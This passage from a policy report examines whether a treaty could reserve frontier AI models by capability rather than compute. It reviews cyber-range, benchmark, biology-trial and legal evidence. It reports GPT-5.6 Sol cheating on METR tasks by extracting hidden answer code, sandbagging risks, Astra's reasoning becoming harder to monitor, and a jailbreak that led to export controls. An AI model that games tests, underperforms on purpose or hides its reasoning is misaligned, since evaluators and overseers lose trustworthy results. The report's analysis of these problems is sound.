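People who design a dangerous-capability evaluation begin with a threat scenario, which sets out who might cause harm and how a model would help them. They usually cannot test the scenario directly, because that would mean attacking a real company or making a real pathogen, so they choose tasks to stand in for it. Then they plan the elicitation by deciding which version of the model to use, what tools to give it and how long to let it work. The model's attempts produce a score, and someone has to judge whether that score meets the threshold for dangerous capability.

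The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives its results for an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated company network, and tested whether a model could take it over when directed by an attacker who already had access. A complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

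From this, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

A treaty could not leave the final judgement so open. If it reserved any model "able to take over a corporate network without human help", governments could disagree about whether this model qualified, with one citing the three complete takeovers and another the seven failures and the absence of defenders. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, found capability thresholds more closely linked to harm than compute thresholds, and easier to apply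 than direct estimates of risk. But it listed how to determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold as an open question. Negotiators would have to agree in advance on the test network, the number of attempts and the number of successes required.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

One completed takeover proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions. A failure has more possible explanations. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. Its scores on the ranges were also still rising when it reached the token limit, so it would probably have got further with a higher limit.

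AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that estimates of what frontier models can do may change without any new release. An inspector who had judged in April that the model could not carry out industrial attacks would have had to test it again.

Ten attempts are also few. If the two checkpoints had been equally able, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would still have arisen by chance about a third of the time. When a model fails every attempt, statisticians can calculate the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

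**highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

*n* is the number of independent attempts. After 10 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, and an attacker with that rate would have a better than even chance of succeeding within three tries. About 50 failures would lower this upper limit to 6 per cent, and about 300 would lower it to 1 per cent. The formula accounts only for chance and assumes that an attacker would use the same prompts, tools and budget as the testers. Repeating a test does not show what a better set-up would achieve.

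Changing the set-up can make a very large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two *harnesses*, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Testers also varied how much the model reasoned before each move:

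| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extended reasoning than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less (about $19,000) than the one that scored 62.7 per cent (about $26,000). Testers who had only the Standard harness could have spent more money and still missed most of the improvement.

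ARC Prize now reports both figures because the Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features built for it. A treaty would need both figures, because it has to treat every country's models alike and an attacker will use whatever software works best. If the parties had set a limit of 80 per cent on this test, the choice of harness alone would have decided whether Astra was a reserved model.

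Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead even careful readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which the outlet had itself printed, of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, while Astra's 99.9 per cent came from a different harness.

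### When a model cheats

Even a success can be hard to interpret if the model broke the rules to achieve it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

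When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
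|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may give too low a figure, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it never did, although finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is also a skill that treaty drafters might care about. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. A treaty that reserved models with a time horizon above 50 hours would have permitted GPT-5.6 Sol under the usual rule and reserved it under the other two.

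METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may be a sensible judgement, but a rival government would have to accept OpenAI's figures as part of the evidence. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two teams could get different results even if they agreed on scoring.

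### A trial with people in a laboratory

The usual threat scenario for biological weapons is a novice who could not make a virus alone but might manage it with a chatbot's help. Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this ability helps beginners in the laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience.

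The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off. The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the participants produced a type of virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

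Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three tasks. The trial had too few successes to establish much about the main measure. The 95 per cent confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

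The AI group did better on most of the other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helps these users somewhat, but a very large effect is unlikely with these models.

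The novices may not have gotten all the help the models could give. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube above any single model. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner might not notice the mistake. For these reasons, and because newer models have improved, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their tasks also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

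A treaty based on written tests would probably have classified these models as dangerous, while the trial found a modest benefit at most. The trial measured something closer to what governments worry about, but it took two months of laboratory time, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Developers had released newer models by then, so a treaty that depended on such trials would have a longer recognition lag. The trials may be more useful for checking how well quick, cheap tests predict what people can actually do.

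### Tests that wear out or contain errors

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025. The best model at launch solved about 5 per cent of them, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 per cent, or all but one of the 41 unpublished problems. QbitAI reported that Epoch AI declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell better models apart.

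The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, although expert mathematicians had written and checked them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that by the end of the review in June, Epoch AI had dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Most of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent must still be real, because faulty problems could explain only part of the early failures.

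Programming tests have had worse flaws. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from real bugs in open-source software. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the automatic check required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used another name.

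That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the test. A perfect programmer might therefore have scored no more than about 84 per cent, though a model that had seen the answers could score higher. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent. OpenAI found that models from all three developers it examined (itself, Anthropic and Google) could reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Some errors in the test therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and nobody could tell from the score how large each effect was. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

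OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the new test's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while human engineers found 249. If reviewers working for one company differ by that much, experts from two rival governments would probably differ by more.

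Memorised answers are a particular risk in hacking tests, because software flaws become public once someone fixes them. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0 per cent on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, down from 78.5 per cent on the original. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers.

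Saturation matters less when a test sets a treaty threshold than when it ranks models. If the test measures the dangerous ability itself, a model that scores 97 per cent has the reserved ability, and inspectors do not need to know which of two such models is better. But most tests measure something easier than the dangerous ability. AISI expects cyber ranges without defenders to become too easy to distinguish the most capable models, and plans new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If every new model passed the test named in a treaty, the parties would have to reserve all of them or agree that the test was too easy.

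A treaty meant to last should therefore describe the ability in words and let a technical body choose and replace the tests, much as the authority planned in 1946 could have moved its line. The drawback is that whoever writes the next test also decides which models are reserved, and a government whose companies are ahead has a reason to prefer an easier or a harder test. Revising a compute limit is also politically difficult, but both sides can at least see how much the limit has changed.

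Tests built from unsolved problems can avoid some faults of older tests. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, so no model could have learned the answers. The problems are written in a language that lets a computer check each proof. This approach is harder to use for dangerous abilities, because testers would need unfixed software flaws or unsolved weapons problems, and a model that succeeded would produce something harmful.

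### Deliberate underperformance

The discussion so far assumes that everyone involved wants an accurate result. But a reservation gives developers a reason not to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, or sandbag. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This does not show that the model underperformed, and its cheating suggests it was trying to score well. However, the ability to recognise a test is one of the conditions for sandbagging.

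AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes two checks for hidden abilities. Auditors could train the model further on the kind of task being tested, on the theory that a hidden ability would quickly reappear. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks these checks would probably work, but it offers no experimental evidence and describes all its proposals as tentative.

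The first check also has an ambiguous result. If the model improves after further training, it may have been hiding the ability, or the auditors may have just taught it. The distinction would matter less under a treaty that followed the 1946 rule on minor alterations, because inspectors would treat a model as reserved if it showed the ability after a little training, whatever the cause. If the model does not improve, inspectors still cannot rule out that a better training method would have worked.

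Inspectors could also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR had this access for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits OpenAI with not training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because such training would have encouraged it to hide its intentions. But this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the model to avoid monitoring. Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

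METR points out that good behaviour would not be conclusive either. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders who test a model before release cannot rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

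### Whether a rival state could trust the result

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had remote access to both the final model and a version without safeguards, which ran on OpenAI's computers. A friendly evaluator can assume that the company connected it to the right model, but a rival state would want proof. Shavit's verification scheme might provide some, because inspectors could compare a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the tested model with the hashes stored on the company's chips. The capability criterion would then depend on the same chip inspections that a compute limit needs.

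The evaluator may also lack independence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same terms applied when METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

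States would also argue about who picks the tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in the original version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of the others (about 11%), so there is no sign in these results that access helped. A rival government might still refuse to accept a test that a competitor had paid for and partly seen. Withholding problems is a useful safeguard, but each party to a treaty would want to withhold problems of its own.

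Both the inspectors and the company would have secrets to protect. To test a model's full abilities, inspectors need a version without safeguards and preferably its raw reasoning, which would also help a competitor train its own model by distillation. The tests are also sensitive, since a realistic cyber range reveals which weaknesses its designers know about, and a realistic weapons test may contain classified information. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists could measure each other's nuclear explosions from outside the bomb. Nobody has demonstrated a comparable way for a rival to learn that an AI model lacks an ability without learning much else about it.

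In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to accept embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. AI Futures Project had already proposed assessors with the same access as employees. Evaluators with such access could test model versions that a company uses only internally, repeat tests as training continues, and see whether the company's own engineers get better results than the official test did. This would address weak elicitation and changing checkpoints more directly than any new benchmark, provided that the company let the evaluators publish their findings.

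The pledges are voluntary and come from two American companies. No Chinese developer has made one, and they would not cover either government's secret projects. Evaluators chosen by the American companies would also not reassure China. A treaty would require each side to place its own inspectors, or people it trusted, inside the other's laboratories. But one reason the AI Futures Project gives for slowing American development is that Chinese companies would have less advanced models and algorithms to copy or steal, and an inspector with an employee's access could see both the models and the algorithms.

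## What laws and company policies with thresholds have shown

No law or company policy in force reserves AI development to an international body. Governments have set compute or capability thresholds for milder purposes, such as deciding which developers must file reports or offer their models for testing, and leading companies have set capability thresholds for themselves. These rules are the closest thing to a practical test of the two criteria. A reservation would probably cause more dispute than they have, because a company has less reason to fight a reporting duty than a ban.

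### American compute thresholds

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order was concerned with what models might be able to do, such as make it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, but it used compute figures as a stand-in until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. Companies had to report large training runs they were planning, so the rule applied before training.

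The order also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. Such a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about a month, so the cluster and training thresholds covered roughly the same activity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished its detailed reporting rules.

Other American rules and bills have used the same figure for training compute:

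| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (federal export rule) | 10^26 | Developer has not published the weights | Obtain a licence to send the weights to most countries | Dropped May 2025, just before companies had to comply |
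| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut the model down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |

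When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but mostly requires companies to publish what they are doing. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder measures should carry lighter duties, but it isn't clear evidence for the principle, because SB 53 also followed a year of negotiation and a report from experts Newsom had convened.

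The revenue condition in California and New York spares small firms. A treaty could not borrow it, because a government laboratory has no revenue.

Rules with the same compute threshold can differ in what they count toward it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53, California's current law, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Its model is below a threshold of 10^26 if only pre-training counts, but above it under SB 53.

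### The European presumption

The EU AI Act's legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the compute figure of 10^25 operations only determines who bears the burden of proof. The Act has three powers that the European Commission or a provider can use to correct wrong results from the compute figure.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can rebut the presumption only in exceptional cases, based on the model's particular characteristics. The provider's duties continue unless the Commission accepts its argument.

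The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under the Act, the Commission should consider factors including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The number of users measures reach, which input and capability criteria do not capture. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

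The Commission can also change the figure, or add benchmarks to it, through a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. They can extend that period to six months.

No use of these three powers had become public by the end of 2025. The Act also postponed the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Europe has shown that legislators can write a mixed criterion with ways to correct it, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

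Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. An outside firm that gave a model reasoning training on the scale of o1's would probably stay well below that threshold. This may be a reasonable simplification for paperwork, but a reservation with the same rule would not cover the "subtle alterations" that the consultants of 1946 deliberately included.

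### How many models a fixed figure catches

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow by about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023.

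| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In this forecast, the number of models added above the threshold grows each year. Kumar and Manning warn that the figures are not counts of models subject to European law, since some models will not be available in Europe and image or video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. However, their database omits many less prominent models, and their count ignores companies that modify existing ones. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of growth rate, and they call their weighting subjective.

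The forecast also includes a threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. This would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. That adds up to roughly 55 models over the forecast period, compared with about 135 new models above Europe's 10^25 threshold. If both medians are right, more than half of the models that Europe presumes to match the most advanced will have used less than a tenth of the leader's compute. The Commission would have to hear many rebuttals or raise the 10^25 threshold.

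Under a notification rule, too many filings mainly create a staffing problem. If training runs above 10^25 operations were reserved to an international body, it would have to run, authorise or forbid each one. A moving threshold would keep the body's workload steadier but, like Hooker's yearly ranking, would let dangerous models drop out of the reserved group as the largest runs grew.

### A classified capability threshold

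The United States adopted a capability threshold with no compute figure in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

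Under Trump's AI executive order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order states that nothing in the section on this process authorises compulsory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a draft had a 90-day review, and that an early version would have made the process mandatory.

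Because the benchmark concerns hacking, it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

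Secrecy keeps the test questions out of training data and protects what the designers know about software weaknesses, but it gives developers no way to dispute a result. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying that developers can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI companies, check the assessments while the agencies still make the final decision.

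Officials finished the framework for companies by the early August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified only the benchmark and its threshold, not the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House still decided not to publish the framework and showed it to a select group of companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or which models they covered.

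The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it would prevent the United States from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, it would rule out the joint testing that a capability treaty needs.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration restricted two models under a different law. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. The Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using both, including its own employees and people living in the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the two models for all customers.

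The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statutory power to set interim export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a specific company that it needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that Commerce often sends such private letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. When its article appeared, the government had not published the order or the reasons for it.

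A legal analysis in Harvard Law Review questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. It also notes that the letter named two models, which Commerce could in principle have added to its list of controlled items instead. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework had added a whole class of models, defined by training compute, to that list. Export law can therefore support a general rule with a published input criterion as well as an order against one company.

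Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the evidence came from a report by Amazon. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

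Anthropic had an interest in describing the problem as small. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report's contents, but she had received it from Anthropic. The government did not publish its own case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was justified.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic made commitments in return and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks the reported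 technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. The government requested, but did not order, a more limited release, so OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

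The restriction is weak evidence of how a published capability threshold would work, because officials acted seven weeks before the classified benchmark was due and were responding to a weakness in a model's safeguards rather than to a test score. It is better evidence of what happens when officials can restrict a model for its abilities without first defining a limit. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, and thousands of hours of testing had not produced a general jailbreak. This cooperation did not help Anthropic foresee the order. But officials acted within days of the launch, faster than legislators or treaty negotiators could have.

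Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, also accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use unpublished standards to hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Tom's Hardware quotes a similar warning from Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the designation. That dispute does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but without a published threshold Anthropic had no way to show that it had been treated like everyone else.

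### Company thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic had their own capability thresholds before either American order on capabilities or export controls affected them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical level if it could open a new route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. An internal group reviews the tests and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

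The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest level, for hacking. It still released the model, but limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. If development of models at that level had been reserved to an international body, OpenAI would have lost the right to develop the model.

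Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links security measures and safeguards to capabilities, such as being able to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The early versions also used an input criterion to schedule tests. Anthropic would evaluate a model again once its *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold since the last evaluation, and would use the results to decide what to do.

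Both companies have applied stricter safeguards as a precaution when their tests could not rule out a dangerous ability. This is sensible, since failing to find an ability does little to prove that a model lacks it. The same precaution would be much harder to write into a reservation, because a state would lose the right to develop a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone gives up influence to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. OpenAI's clause about competitors follows the same reasoning. A treaty that bound all the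 leading developers would answer this argument, but only while each government believed the others were complying.

Six companies have agreed on some common controls in a separate, voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones set in December: an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones don't include a shared threshold for deciding that a model is dangerous.

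### Certainty, revision and political pressure

Developers could predict their obligations better under the compute rules than they can under Executive Order 14409. A company planning a training run could calculate whether it would exceed 10^26 operations, though there could be disputes about which stages to count. Under the order, a company can ask the government about a model but cannot calculate the answer itself, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

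This predictability did not make the American compute rules last. A new administration revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after he signed it, and dropped the AI Diffusion Framework four months after Commerce published it. Officials had the power to adjust the figure in either rule to keep up with better training methods, but nobody had done so. California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

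The NSA can revise its threshold faster than any of these bodies, and without telling anyone. Speed is useful for a test that models may soon outgrow. But between rival states, a threshold would lose much of its value if one government changed it unannounced. If one country's new model was not designated, the other country could not tell whether the model was weak or the threshold had changed.

Case-by-case control has so far affected fewer models than a fixed compute threshold would have. The government is publicly known to have held back three models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by order and GPT-5.6 by request. The consequences for each were heavier than having to file with the European Commission, since two of the models were off the market for more than two weeks.

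Politicians can interfere with either kind of rule, but at different points. With a compute threshold, they argue over the number when they write the law and again when they try to repeal it, and the result is public. With a capability rule, officials must make a new decision for every model, often from evidence they cannot publish. The European Commission must give reasons when it designates a model, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The June letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce's under secretary for export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

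A capability criterion also depends on the independence of the people who run the tests. The Commerce Department's testing centre lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quoted two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Some people told the news agency that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

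## How long dangerous capabilities take to appear and be recognised

Even with independent testers, an authority can find a dangerous capability only after a model has acquired it. By then, the developer has bought the chips and done at least part of the training. How well a capability criterion works therefore depends on how long the authority takes to find the capability and what can happen in the meantime.

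### From the chip order to the release

A developer orders chips, installs them in a data centre, and uses them to pre-train and then post-train a model. Its staff then use the model, testers evaluate it, and the developer releases it. These stages overlap, since engineers often use an early version while colleagues are still training it.

| Stage | Time taken | Where an input criterion could stop the work | Where a capability criterion could stop the work |
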